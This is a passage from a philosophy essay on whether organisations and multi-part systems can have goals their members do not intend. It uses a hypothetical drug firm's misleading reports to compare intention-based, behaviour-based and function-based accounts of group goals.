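# Attributing goals to groups and artificial agents whose members or parts do not intend the outcome

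## The question and the terms it needs

People often talk about organisations as if they had minds. They say that the Federal Reserve believes interest rates should stay low, or that a court wants to make an example of somebody. They have begun to talk the same way about AI systems, including systems made of many programs working together. This is usually harmless, because somebody inside the organisation has the belief or aim. The meaning is much less clear when an organisation or machine reliably produces an outcome that none of its members or parts intends. Is that outcome a goal of the whole, or only something the whole causes?

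The answer matters because blame often depends on it. *When Do Groups Know*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, discusses the oil company BP, which said that the dispersants used to clean up its oil spill were safe. If that was a lie, BP must have believed that they were unsafe, so anyone who calls it a lie needs to explain how a company can believe something. Similarly, anyone who says that a company set out to deceive needs to explain how a company can have aims.

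Suppose a drug firm sends doctors a quarterly report on how its medicines did in trials. Every sentence in the reports is true. But the front page lists the benefits while an appendix lists the patients who dropped out, and doctors come away thinking the medicines work better than they do. No employee intends to mislead anyone. The case comes in three versions.

In version 1 the firm adopted the format because it is cheap to produce. The firm would keep using it even if every doctor read the appendix and none were misled, because it would still be cheap.

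In version 2, the firm has regional offices, each with its own report format. Each quarter, the office with the highest sales gets a bonus and the other offices copy its format. The misleading format wins every time because misled doctors prescribe more. The people who run the bonus scheme look at sales figures, and nobody has to work out why the format sells for it to keep winning.

Version 3 starts like version 2, but then a regulator bans the format. The offices try other formats, some clear and some not. The bonus scheme stays the same, and after a few quarters the firm settles on a new format that misleads doctors in a different way.

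Version 1 and version 3 may seem to call for different answers, even though no employee intends to mislead anyone in either. Anyone who answers them differently needs to explain what, other than an employee's intention, makes the difference.

### Goals, intentions and side effects

A goal is an outcome towards which a system's behaviour is directed, whether or not anything in the system represents that outcome. The definition leaves open what makes behaviour "directed" because that is most of what the parties disagree about.

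An intention is a more specific state, in which an agent is committed to bringing something about and which guides what the agent does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three guises of intention. A writer can intend to finish an article by the end of the month, type with the further intention of writing an opening sentence, and type the words intentionally. Most philosophers now explain the second and third guises in terms of a mental state of intending. A minority, inspired by Elizabeth Anscombe, deny that intending is a mental state and treat it as already being on the way to doing the thing. The definition above follows the majority and takes the element of commitment from Bratman (1987), who treats intentions as parts of plans, which organise what a person does over time and with other people. A strong desire need not do that, since someone can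 badly want a cigarette all afternoon and have no plan to smoke one.

In this report, an agent is anything to which one can ascribe goals, representations of the world, and actions that fit both. People are agents in this sense, and a group agent is a group that meets the definition in its own right. The idea of a group agent comes mostly from Christian List and Philip Pettit.

A side effect is an outcome that behaviour causes but is not directed at. Any action has many side effects, and the standard illustration comes from Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*. A man flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler that he is at home. Davidson holds that the man has done one thing, which has four descriptions. The man's desire to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler, although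 the flipping and the alerting are the same event.

Davidson holds that a reason for an action consists of a favourable attitude towards actions with some property and a belief that this action, under a certain description, has that property. Flipping the switch and alerting the prowler were the same action, so if the description made no difference, the man's reason for alerting the prowler would be that he wanted to turn on the light. That is absurd. An action's aim therefore depends on how the agent conceives of it, although its effects do not depend on how anyone conceives of it.

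A person can be responsible for an effect, in the thin sense of having brought it about, without having aimed at it. Once somebody has done one thing, as Davidson puts it, "each consequence presents us with a deed", so the man did alert the prowler. In another of Davidson's examples, a naval officer presses a button that he thinks will summon a steward with his tea, but it fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*. Sinking the *Bismarck* is something the officer did. If a wave had thrown him against the button, we would not count him as the agent of the sinking, because he would have done nothing intentionally. Consequences therefore count as somebody's deeds only if that person did something intentionally, but the consequences themselves need not be intended.

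For the drug firm this means that "the firm misled its doctors" may be true and still tell us very little. The sentence might report a deed of the tea-and-torpedo kind. (It might not even do that, if a firm can do nothing intentionally in the first place. Then the format misled the doctors roughly as a falling branch breaks a window.)

The man did not know that he was alerting the prowler. Effects that the agent foresees are harder to classify. In *Intention*, Ferrero describes an electrician who flips the switch only to show that the circuit works. She predicts that the room will light up, because the bulb happens to be a strong one, but she does not care whether it does; a dim LED that did not light the room would have served her just as well. Ferrero asks whether lighting the room is unintentional in the same way as alerting a prowler she had no idea was there, and points out that Davidson's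 account does not explicitly deal with such cases. On the definitions given here, lighting the room is a foreseen side effect, because she could have achieved her purpose without it.

In an example that goes back to Anscombe, a man who is paid to pump water into the cistern of a house learns that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intention, he poisons the inhabitants intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires to harm them. If that is right, "she did it intentionally" does not entail "she intended it" in ordinary English, and a witness who says that the drug firm misled doctors intentionally may mean only that somebody there knew doctors would be misled and went ahead.

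### Four ways for nobody to intend it

"No employee intends to mislead doctors" sounds like a single fact about the firm. It could be any of four.

The employees may not know that the report misleads doctors, since nobody has ever asked a doctor what she took away from it. If so, they mislead doctors without intending to, just as the man who flipped the light switch alerted the prowler without knowing he was there.

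The members may know about the outcome but not favour it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* describes a group of politicians who vote to ban an abortion procedure under pressure from their constituents, though none of them personally believes it should be outlawed. Similarly, every manager at a drug firm could privately wish the reports were clearer but sign them off because head office expects it. This is the weakest of the four readings, because people often intend things they do not favour, as the politicians presumably did when they passed the ban. Showing that nobody in a group wanted an outcome therefore does not show that nobody intended it.

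A group's members may foresee an outcome without aiming at it. Double effect is the doctrine that it can matter morally whether a harm is intended or merely foreseen, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on it gives the usual example of two bombers. The terror bomber means to kill civilians, because their deaths will weaken the enemy's resolve. The strategic bomber aims at a military target but knows that civilians will die. A compliance officer at the firm is like the strategic bomber if they foresee that a third of the readers will misunderstand the front page but approve it to meet Friday's deadline.

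Or each employee may intend only a part of the work. One picks the trials to summarise, another designs the front page, and a third decides to send the appendix as a separate file. No single choice misleads anybody, but together they mislead doctors. It matters here whether anyone has an idea of the whole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013), the philosopher R. G. Collingwood thought that a person takes part in a joint undertaking if he has a general idea of it, however vague, a specific idea of his own part, and the knowledge that he has partners. Sailors who work a boat together meet that condition even if none of them could describe the whole manoeuvre. The drug firm's employees meet it for producing the quarterly report, but not for misleading doctors, because none of them has even a vague idea of doing that.

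These readings can overlap, and all of them may be true of one firm, in different departments. Distinguishing them is useful because evidence against one may not be evidence against the others. For example, an email in which the compliance officer predicts the misreading refutes the claim that nobody knew, but it doesn't show that anyone aimed at the misreading.

### Three kinds of account

On an intention-based account, a goal may be attributed only where some agent has a matching intention. The drug firm aims at misleading doctors only if some agent is committed to misleading them and that commitment guides what happens. Versions 1, 2 and 3 then differ only if one of them has such an agent and the others do not. Supporters of the account disagree about who can have the intention. John Searle holds that all intentions are in individual brains, including those people express by saying "we",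 so the firm itself cannot have one. Others allow that a suitably organised group can have intentions of its own.

Behaviour-based accounts let us attribute a goal to a system when doing so best explains and predicts what it does, whether or not it has a matching internal state. The best-known version is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires and acting rationally on them. Applying this approach to the drug firm means looking at how it responds when circumstances change, as they do with the regulator's ban in version 3. One obvious objection is that a useful description need not be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that false theories sometimes explain a good deal, but maintains that explanatory power is at least initial evidence that our talk of group beliefs and aims is not simply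 false.

On the function-based account, a practice aims at the effect that explains why people kept or copied it. Biologists reason in a similar way when they say that the heart is for pumping blood and not for making a thumping noise. It does both, but hearts exist because they pump blood. For the drug firm, the question is why the format is still in use. In version 1, part of the explanation is its price. In version 2, the format survives because it misleads doctors, whether or not anyone has noticed. But it also survives because it sells medicines, and bonuses depend only on the sales, so the account needs a way to decide which part of the explanation is the aim.

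### Whether a group's attitude is its members' attitudes

On a summative view, a group has an attitude only if some or most of its members have it. A non-summative view denies this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a summative view to Anthony Quinton and gives the simplest formula in Margaret Gilbert's wording: a group believes something if and only if all or most of its members believe it.

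Gilbert argues that the simple formula is too weak. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates her point with a philosophy department in which every member thinks that eating meat is immoral but keeps quiet for fear of the others' reaction. It would be odd to say that the department holds this view. Gilbert thinks the formula would still be too weak if it also required the members' agreement to be common knowledge among them. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a company that has a dress code committee and a telephone committee with the same members. All of them think that spandex is unsuitable for the office, and all of them know that they agree. The dress code committee may well have a view about spandex, but the telephone committee has none, although the people and their beliefs are identical. Both examples suggest that agreement among the members is not enough for a group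 attitude, and the politicians who vote for a ban that none of them believes in suggest that it is not necessary either. Most writers on the subject side with Gilbert, but J. Angelo Corlett has defended the simple formula.

Intentions raise the same difficulty. You and I can each intend to visit the Taj Mahal tomorrow without intending to visit it together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on collective intentionality adds that this can be true even if each of us knows of the other's plan.

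"Non-summative" covers more than one kind of state, however. In *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups*, Roelofs separates aggregate states, which all or most members have individually, from joint states, which several people have together, and group states, which belong to the group as an agent in its own right. As an example of group states, a court can believe that the defendant did it, want to punish such acts harshly and sentence accordingly, even if most of the judges do not have all of those attitudes. Joint states are more contentious. Gilbert thinks that two people can still jointly intend to finish a task after each has privately given up on it, provided that neither has said so. Roelofs sees the appeal of this view but disagrees, arguing that what survives is their commitment to each other.

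On a summative view of intention, the drug firm cannot intend to mislead doctors, since none of its employees does. A non-summative view allows that the firm could have this intention but does not show that it does. The politicians held a vote and the court passed a sentence, so in both cases there is a collective act to point to. The drug firm has no comparable act, because nobody there ever put misleading doctors on an agenda.

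## Accounts that require someone to intend the outcome

However, people often do things together without formally arranging it first, as when two friends walk to the station together. So before deciding whether the employees mislead doctors together, we need to know how doing something together differs from merely doing it at the same time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* takes its main example from John Searle. When it starts to rain, people sitting around a park all run to a shelter in the middle. In a second case, the same people make exactly the same movements as dancers performing a piece. Only the dancers are acting together, and Searle concludes that the difference lies in what the people intend. Most philosophers who write about acting together agree, but they disagree about what kind of intention it is and what it takes to share one.

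### What has to be in people's heads

Searle thinks that each dancer has an intention she could express by saying "we are running to the shelter", and that her intention to run there herself derives from it. *Collective Intentions and Actions* (Searle 2010, first published in 1990) calls such we-intentions primitive, meaning that they cannot be analysed into intentions of the form "I intend". According to *There are No Primitive We-Intentions* (2015), someone with a we-intention sees her own action as a contribution through which the group pursues its goal. But the we-intention is still a state of one person. A man who thinks he is helping a stranger push her stalled car can have one even if she is only stretching her calves before a run, or if he is hallucinating and nobody is there.

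Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller tried to build we-intentions out of ordinary intentions. On their account, a member of a group has a we-intention if she intends to do her part, believes that the conditions for success obtain, and believes that the members mutually believe this. Searle replies with a class of business school graduates who have all read Adam Smith on the invisible hand. Each intends to help humanity by pursuing his own selfish interests, and expects the others to do the same. They then go their separate ways and make money. They seem to meet Tuomela and Miller's conditions, but Searle thinks they aren't cooperating. He also thinks we can't fix the account by saying that each intends to do his part in a shared activity, because shared activity is what we were trying to explain.

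The drug firm would meet Searle's condition only if its employees thought of what they were doing as "we are misleading doctors". They think something more like "we are getting the report out". That is also a we-intention, so the firm does have shared intentions, but none of them is about misleading anybody. Even if one designer secretly thought "we are misleading doctors" and wrongly supposed that her colleagues were in on it, she would be in the same position as the man pushing the car.

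Michael Bratman thinks that ordinary individual intentions are enough for a shared intention if they interlock in the right way. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, he describes two people who share an intention to travel to Boston together. Each intends that they travel there together, where "together" could just mean on the same plane, to avoid circularity. Each also intends that the other's intention play a part in getting them there, which rules out throwing the other person into the trunk of a car. They intend that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other along the way. Other things equal, each will keep the intention if and only if the other does. All of this is more or less out in the open between them.

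Bratman offers these conditions as sufficient, leaves open whether they are necessary, and sets aside the complications of larger groups. The drug firm fails the conditions, since no employee intends that they mislead anyone, but this alone doesn't show that the firm has no shared intention to mislead. We also need to ask whether anything else at the firm plays the roles Bratman gives to a shared intention, which are to coordinate people's actions and plans in pursuit of the outcome and to give them a framework for bargaining and deliberating about it. Nothing at the firm does, because the employees may bargain about deadlines and argue about fonts, but they never deliberate about how to mislead a doctor. In versions 2 and 3, the offices are competing with one another for the bonus.

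Margaret Gilbert's account is harder to apply because it does not require personal intentions. She holds that people share an intention when they are jointly committed to intend something as a body. The commitment begins when each of them openly expresses readiness for it, and after that nobody can change it or withdraw without the others' agreement. Some philosophers find this last condition too strong, since it seems that people can sometimes withdraw without agreement. Gilbert's reason for it is that if a shared intention consisted only of personal intentions, any member could undo it by changing her mind, and someone who stopped halfway through a walk with a companion without asking would give the companion no grounds for complaint.

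On Gilbert's view, then, the staff could be jointly committed to misleading doctors even if each of them had privately given up on the idea, so the fact that no employee intends to mislead doctors does not rule out a joint commitment to do so. The staff have no such commitment because none of them ever expressed any readiness to mislead doctors. If the regional managers had all agreed to use "whatever format sells", they would be jointly committed to that, but not to misleading doctors, because it is a further fact about doctors that the format which sells misleads them.

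According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kirk Ludwig reads "We painted the house" as a claim about each member of the group: there was one event, the painting of the house, and each of us was an agent of it. Although "we" seems to name a single thing that acted, the sentence can be true without the group being an additional agent. For the group to act *intentionally*, the members must also share an intention, which Ludwig, like Bratman, explains in terms of the intentions of individuals. In the drug firm example, "The employees misled the doctors" can therefore be true, because each employee contributed to misleading them. But "The employees intentionally misled the doctors together" is false, because the employees did not share an intention to mislead them.

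On all four accounts, therefore, there is no shared intention to mislead in versions 1, 2 or 3. If a goal requires a matching intention, misleading doctors is a side effect in all three.

### Why require an intention

Requiring someone to intend the outcome has the advantage of separating aims from accidents, including accidents that happen every time. The picnickers will crowd into the shelter whenever it rains, but nobody would call that their aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more serious example, in which many people each pursue their own projects and together cause severe environmental damage. No one person has enough impact to intend damage on that scale, and the polluters are not integrated enough to intend it as a group. Philosophers dispute whether the polluters do the damage *jointly*, but it would be strange to say that they were aiming at it, however predictable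 it was.

Requiring an intention also ensures that every aim has an agent who intends it. The encyclopedia describes a hypothetical physics graduate student whose funding exists because the United States wants to beat the Soviet Union in the space race. He works on rockets, but he has no interest in the space race and just wants to pay his mortgage. Saying only that "the United States" has the aim doesn't tell us whether he is committed to it. If we say instead that some people share an intention to win the space race, we mean that each of them is committed to it, and we can ask them for their reasons. A regulator told that the drug firm aims to mislead doctors would presumably want to know whom to ask. The usual definitions of deception have the same appeal because they require an intention to mislead.

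### When the staff change

Suppose that everyone at the firm in version 3 is replaced over five years. The regulator then bans the second format, and after a few quarters the offices settle on a third, which misleads doctors in another way. We can explain each employee's actions by her intentions, but we have not yet mentioned any intention, in the old staff or the new, that would lead us to expect the same outcome from both.

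Cripps (2011), in *Collectivities without Intention*, treats this kind of persistence as one mark of a real collectivity. She rejects the view that people form a collectivity only if they think of themselves as one or jointly intend something. On her view, they need only depend on one another to achieve some common purpose, goal or fundamental interest, whether or not they acknowledge it. One of her examples is a village green surrounded by second homes, whose owners come on different days and don't know whether the others use the green. Each wants it to be pleasant, and any of them could spoil it by dropping litter. The green would be equally pleasant if an owner who picks up litter swapped roles with one who merely refrains from dropping any, and it would stay pleasant if some of the houses changed hands. Cripps concludes that a list of what each owner did would leave out a truth about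 what they achieved between them.

I think Cripps is right about that, but the example does not show that a group can have a goal that none of its members has. Every owner wants a pleasant green, and she has to assume that the new owners want one too. Her thesis is also about which people form a unit, not what the unit aims at. The drug firm's employees depend on one another for their wages, so they probably count as a collectivity by her definition, but that doesn't mean its goal is to mislead doctors.

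An individualist can still explain why the outcome persists. The staff of each office intend to win the bonus, new recruits arrive under the same scheme, and misled doctors prescribe more. The scheme lasts because people keep running it. Ludwig, in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, holds that every social practice essentially involves some collective intentional behaviour. On that view, paying bonuses does too. Intentions therefore explain the stability, although they are not intentions to mislead.

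I think this explains the stability well. But it also shows a difference between version 1, where the format would survive even if it misled nobody, and version 3, where the firm drops formats that don't sell and so keeps ending up with ones that mislead. We can describe that difference with an intention-based account, but we have to call the outcome a side effect in both versions. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether there can be aims without intentions.

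### Collective goals

Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2022), in *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly*, think that the accounts above conflate the question of what distinguishes acting jointly from acting in parallel with the question of which mental states cause people's actions when they act jointly. The usual strategy is to answer the first by answering the second, but after four decades its supporters still disagree about which states these are. Butterfill and Sinigaglia propose to answer the first question without appealing to any states of the agents. They allow that people who act jointly may have shared intentions, and may even always have them.

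The idea starts from an ambiguity, which Butterfill's lecture slides, *Collective Goals*, illustrate with the sentence "The injections saved her life". This could mean that a woman had several injections over the years and each saved her life, in which case her life must have been in danger more than once. It could also mean that she had two injections on one occasion, each necessary but neither enough by itself. The two injections would then have saved her life together, and it need only have been in danger once.

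"The goal of their actions is to find a new home" is ambiguous in the same way. It may mean that each action has that goal, or that the actions have it when taken together. A collective goal is an outcome that several actions have as their goal when taken together. Each action may also have that goal by itself, but that is not enough to make the goal collective.

One answer to what makes an agent's actions directed to an outcome is that she has an intention which coordinates them in a way that would normally help to bring it about. Butterfill and Sinigaglia borrow an idea from Jonathan Bennett to generalise this, allowing any "state, structure or situation" to do the coordinating, including a habit or a biological function. Several agents' actions are collectively directed to an outcome if some state, structure or situation helps to coordinate *all* of them in a way that would normally facilitate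 it. In foraging honeybees, scent marks and other signals might do this. Butterfill and Sinigaglia point out that it is possible to discover a goal before its mechanism, as biologists did when they found that certain ants tend and feed a fungus well before knowing much about what in the ants makes them do it.

The notion of a collective goal distinguishes between two bear hunts. In one, two hunters from villages on opposite sides of a mountain, who do not know of each other, happen to shoot at the same bear at the same moment. In the other, two friends hide in a tree and shoot at a bear together. In each hunt, the two shots together kill the bear, though neither would have been fatal alone. All four people are trying to kill a bear, so the hunts do not differ in whether the hunters' actions are directed at the same outcome. But only the friends' actions are coordinated to bring about the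 bear's death, so only their actions have it as a collective goal.

Butterfill and Sinigaglia admit that somebody in the audience nearly always disagrees when they present such cases, and they do not claim that their account of acting jointly is correct. They think the way to test it is to look for mechanisms that give actions collective goals. They cite one experimental study of this kind, which concluded that motor representations, the states that guide bodily movement, can be such a mechanism.

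As it stands, the definition allows an outcome to be a collective goal even if no member pursues it, wants it or has any idea of it. A bonus scheme certainly counts as a structure that coordinates what people do. But the definition then lets in far too much. In version 1, the report template coordinates the employees' work and makes doctors more likely to be misled than if employees laid out their own pages. Misleading doctors and using up paper would therefore both be collective goals in version 1, even though the firm uses the format only because it is cheap.

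The slides contain a milder case, in which strangers on a crowded street would have the collective goal of not colliding, since they coordinate their movements and this makes collisions less likely. It is milder because each stranger wants to avoid collisions, whereas nobody at the firm wants to use up paper. Bratman uses almost the same example, which he takes from Gilbert, to illustrate people who are *not* acting together.

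To exclude side effects, we would have to add a condition, perhaps that the actions are coordinated in this way *because* it helps to bring the outcome about. Butterfill and Sinigaglia could accept this, since they call their proposal theoretically modest and say that nothing else in their argument depends on its details. But they attribute goals to actions and not to agents, to avoid arguing about whether an ant can have a goal. Even with the added condition, then, their account could show at most that the employees' actions have the goal of misleading doctors. We would need a further argument to show that *the firm* has that goal. The injections do not help here. They show that several things can together cause what none of them causes alone, but nobody supposes that the injections had the goal of saving the woman's life.

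### Whether the organisation itself can intend

The group itself may be what intends the outcome. Butterfill (2025), in *Three strategies for shared intention*, says that one of the first things to decide is whether a single mental state can have more than one subject, in the way that siblings share a parent. Searle, Bratman and Ludwig all build their accounts from states that each belong to one person. Stoutland (2008), in *The Ontology of Social Agency*, thinks this shows an individualist bias, which philosophers encourage by their choice of examples. They write about painting a house or moving a piano, which one person could conceivably do alone, rather than playing a symphony, passing a law or declaring a stock dividend, which nobody can. Stoutland says that the orchestra, the parliament or the company itself does these things and intends to do them.

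Stoutland distinguishes groups we call "they", such as the people who nailed up a board this morning, from groups we call "it", such as a senate or a company. The first kind usually lasts no longer than the job, while the second can outlive its members and typically has rules by which certain people's decisions count as the group's. He thinks a company may set a sales target for next year that nobody there shares, because the figure is a compromise between several managers who each wanted a different one.

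Stoutland also argues, against Bratman in particular, that an agent can intend only to do something herself. I can't intend that you buy me dinner, although I can intend to do something that might get you to. So if a group's action fulfils an intention, the intention must belong to the group. Bratman avoids this conclusion by letting a person "intend that we" do something. Stoutland objects that Bratman introduced this technical notion for the purpose, and that it assumes what Bratman needs to prove.

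Bratman can answer at least part of this. If I know that you will keep your intention to go to Boston as long as I keep mine, and that we will then probably go, whether we go is to some extent under my control, so I can intend it like other things I control. Stoutland would still object that the object of an intention should be an activity and not a state of affairs, though I'm not sure how much that matters. The sales target is also less of a problem for Bratman than it looks, because he thinks one of the functions of a shared intention is to structure bargaining. Managers who each prefer a different figure can bargain and settle on one that none of them prefers, and each can then intend that the company pursue it, just as two people who disagree about the colour of a house can agree on a third colour and start painting.

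Stoutland also insists that an organisation's beliefs and intentions need not be located in a brain. He thinks attitudes explain actions the way a tree's rot explains why it fell in the wind. The wind, not the rot, pushed the tree over, but the tree would have stood if it had been sound. Similarly, a quartet would have played differently if it had not intended to play Mozart. An individualist can agree with all of this and still ask what, other than facts about the four players, makes it true that the quartet intended to play Mozart.

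Even if Stoutland is right that organisations have intentions of their own, the drug firm does not intend to mislead doctors. Stoutland holds that a group acts only if it does something intentionally, and that what it does intentionally depends on its reasons. If the Senate passes a budget to reduce the deficit and this puts people out of work, it increases unemployment inadvertently, because that was not part of its reason. The drug firm uses its format because the format is cheap or because it sells. Misleading doctors is not part of either reason, so the firm does that inadvertently too. Stoutland disagrees with Searle and Bratman about who can have an intention, but he requires one just as they do.

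Baker and Ebling, in *Group Agents and the Phenomenology of Joint Action*, separate the two kinds of case further. Two friends on a run share an understanding of what makes the run worthwhile, and they can change its pace or route as they go. By contrast, their example of someone working for a large university is Kira, an administrator in a diversity office, whose draft goes through the proper channels and becomes part of a university statement that she does not regard as her own. They propose that a group agent's goals are relatively inaccessible to its members and hard for them to revise. They also think that the members are replaceable. Whether the communications director is Clayton, who does not care about recruiting engineering students, or Charlene, who cares deeply, the director would release a statement about it by the same procedure, and the university would have done the same thing.

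Kira is a composite of several real people whom one author heard about from friends, and the argument is that the proposal makes sense of experiences like hers. It does seem to describe them well, but an individualist can explain them without a group agent. The university's goals are inaccessible to Kira because people higher up decide on them, just as people in Washington cared about the space race when the physics student did not. And a practice can be hard for any one person to revise because many people would have to change at once. A driver stuck in a traffic jam, for example, can do very little about it, even though the jam isn't anybody's goal.

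Version 3 of the drug firm fits Baker and Ebling's description in one respect, because an employee would find the outcome at least as hard to change as Kira finds university policy. If she noticed what was happening and designed a clearer report, she would lose the bonus, and her office would copy the winning format next quarter. But Baker and Ebling follow Christian List and Philip Pettit in thinking that a group agent gets its goals through a procedure, such as a vote, that combines its members' attitudes into an attitude of the group. The drug firm has a procedure for choosing formats, and it has never used any procedure to decide whether to mislead doctors.

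## Reading a goal off behaviour

We rarely look for a decision procedure before saying what someone wants. When a neighbour leaves the house with an umbrella, we infer that she believes it is raining and wants to stay dry. We haven't seen her decide anything, but these attitudes explain why she took the umbrella and let us predict that she will open it. On a behaviour-based account, a drug firm can likewise have a goal if attributing that goal to it explains and predicts what it does.

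But other beliefs and desires would explain the umbrella too. The neighbour might want to get soaked and believe that umbrellas attract rain. Before we use this method on a firm, we need to know what makes that explanation worse than the ordinary one.

### Lewis's constraints

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, what he is made of, and how all this would have gone if things had been different. We know nothing about his mind. Lewis asks how the physical facts determine what Karl believes and desires and what his words mean. He wants to know what makes an interpretation of Karl correct. He isn't proposing a practical method, since nobody could have that much information.

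We have to describe the evidence about Karl's behaviour without assuming anything about his intentions. We may say that his fingers moved along a certain path, but not that he signed a cheque.

Lewis lists six principles that an interpretation should satisfy, and two of them do most of the work of finding Karl's goals. The Rationalization Principle requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis would spell this out with decision theory. In its simplest form, the expected utility of an action $a$ is

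$$EU(a)=\sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s),$$

where $P(s)$ is how likely Karl thinks it is that the world is in state $s$, and $U(a,s)$ is how much he wants what would then happen. We have to choose $P$ and $U$ so that, of everything Karl could have done, what he actually did has the highest expected utility or ties for it.

The Principle of Charity requires us to attribute to Karl roughly the beliefs we would have held given his evidence, and roughly our own most basic values. Because the principle allows for his evidence, we should attribute to him the mistakes we would have made in his place. Lewis also allows for differences in upbringing, which might have taught Karl to like raw eel.

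Both explanations of why the neighbour takes an umbrella satisfy the Rationalization Principle, since someone who wants to get soaked and thinks umbrellas attract rain also has a good reason to take one. Charity rules out this second explanation, because the neighbour has presumably had the same experience of umbrellas as everyone else.

The other four principles concern language. Karl should generally try to speak truthfully, a finite set of rules should generate the meanings of his sentences, and what he is disposed to say should normally show what he believes, unless he has a special reason for secrecy. His attitudes should also be the same whether we report them in his language or in ours. Lewis prefers to apply these principles only after we have worked out Karl's beliefs and desires from his behaviour as a whole, treating his speech as just more behaviour. If we treat the drug firm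 in the same way, a mission statement about informing doctors is behaviour to explain, and we need not assume that it states the firm's actual goal.

The result is a list of beliefs and desires, each with a strength and a time. Lewis admits that sometimes no list will fit perfectly and several will be equally good compromises, as may happen with a compulsive thief's confused desires. But he does not believe that two very different lists could both fit *perfectly*. If somebody proved that they could, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints.

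Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, adds that we should interpret Karl as a member of a kind. Suppose that, in one model of calculator, a certain electrical state means that a particular number is in register 17. If a defective calculator of that model is in this state, Lewis says that the number is still in register 17, even if the state does not play its usual role there, because that is what the state means in calculators of that model. It is harder to say what kind of thing the drug firm is. If we interpret it as one of the world's drug firms, and suppose that most of them send out reports to inform doctors, it might count as a defective informer. It is also hard to say what we would want if we were a drug firm, although we would probably want money.

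### Dennett's real patterns

Lewis assumes that Karl has beliefs and desires. Whether a firm has them is part of what we want to know, and *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) offers a way to approach that question. Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is only a mathematical point, but physicists have good reason to take it seriously because it helps them describe real forces. Dennett contrasts it with his "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost. This point is just as well defined, but no one has any reason to care where it is.

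To explain what makes a pattern real, Dennett prints six frames of 900 dots each. The same program produced all of them by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, which makes a row of black bars, and adding varying amounts of random noise. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only a few dots are out of place, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer. The noisiest frame has so many exceptions that describing the bars saves nothing. Dennett holds that a pattern is real if *some* description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anybody has thought of it.

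Goals can shorten descriptions in the same way. We could list which format each office of the drug firm used in each quarter, or we could say that the offices try to sell as much as they can and note the few quarters in which somebody copied the wrong file. The second description also lets us predict, though not exactly, what the offices will do next quarter. Dennett says that a chess player using the intentional stance can usually rule out only ninety per cent of the legal moves, which is still much better than guessing.

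### Interpreting groups

Deborah Tollefsen extends this approach to organisations. *Collective intentionality and the constitution view* (bij de Weg, 2021) summarises her argument. We work out what a person intends from her actions and her situation, without looking in her brain, and we ascribe the intention to her as a whole. It therefore doesn't matter that a group has no brain. If we can make sense of what the group does by treating it as a rational agent, that success justifies the assumptions we made about it.

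Bij de Weg thinks that reading intentions off behaviour is a way to study group intentions but does not explain what they are. He proposes that members constitute a group as marble constitutes a statue. The statue of David has a head and arms, which the piece of marble as such does not, and a group can likewise have intentions that its members lack. Even if he is right, we still have to look at what a particular group does to find out which intentions it has.

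*Collective Belief and the Intentional Strategy* (Kocourek, 2019) gives examples in which attributing an attitude to a group helps explain or predict its behaviour, although few or none of its members have that attitude. Half of a government is certain that an attack is coming and the other half is certain that it isn't, so they compromise on a modest increase in the army's budget. An outsider can explain the increase by saying that the government thought an attack somewhat probable, though no minister thought so. In another example, criminals find out that a police chief has received information about their crime. They say "The police know about us" and rightly expect trouble, although almost no police officer knows about the crime.

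Dennett contrasts the intentional stance with a physical stance, in which we predict a thing's behaviour from its material and the laws of nature, and a design stance, in which we predict it from what the thing is designed to do. For groups, Kocourek takes the physical stance to mean working out what each member thinks and will do. He holds that we talk about a group's attitudes when we don't know enough to do this, so he treats group attitudes as a useful metaphor that better information can displace. For example, students may say that the campus committee wants a new café until somebody points out that its members are just afraid of the chancellor. Tollefsen thinks that group attitudes are real in the way centres of gravity are.

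The two views seem to differ on what we should do once an auditor has explained the bonus scheme to us. Kocourek would presumably have us stop talking about what the firm wants, since we now have a more precise explanation. But we have to redo a member-by-member explanation whenever the staff change, while "the firm goes after sales" still applies. That description therefore remains useful, just as the moon's centre of gravity would to a physicist who could track every one of its particles.

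### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, had a much simpler rule. Quality Digest quotes him as saying that "a good observer will impute the purpose of the system from its actions". He defended the rule in a lecture in Spain that appeared as *What is cybernetics?* (Beer 2002). It would appeal to a consultant, since his clients' systems kept doing something other than what the clients told him they were for. Beer also applied it to a train in west Wales that was full of noisy tourists and had no smoking carriage. He concluded that its purpose was to stop him from working or smoking on the journey. He accepted that this might be absurd, but thought it supported his view that observers impute purposes to systems.

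Taken literally, Beer's rule counts side effects as purposes. Scott Alexander made this objection in 2025 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Under the rule, he wrote, the purpose of a cancer hospital is to cure two-thirds of its patients, and the purpose of New York's buses is to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. But the hospital is trying to cure everyone and often fails, and the buses are for transporting people.

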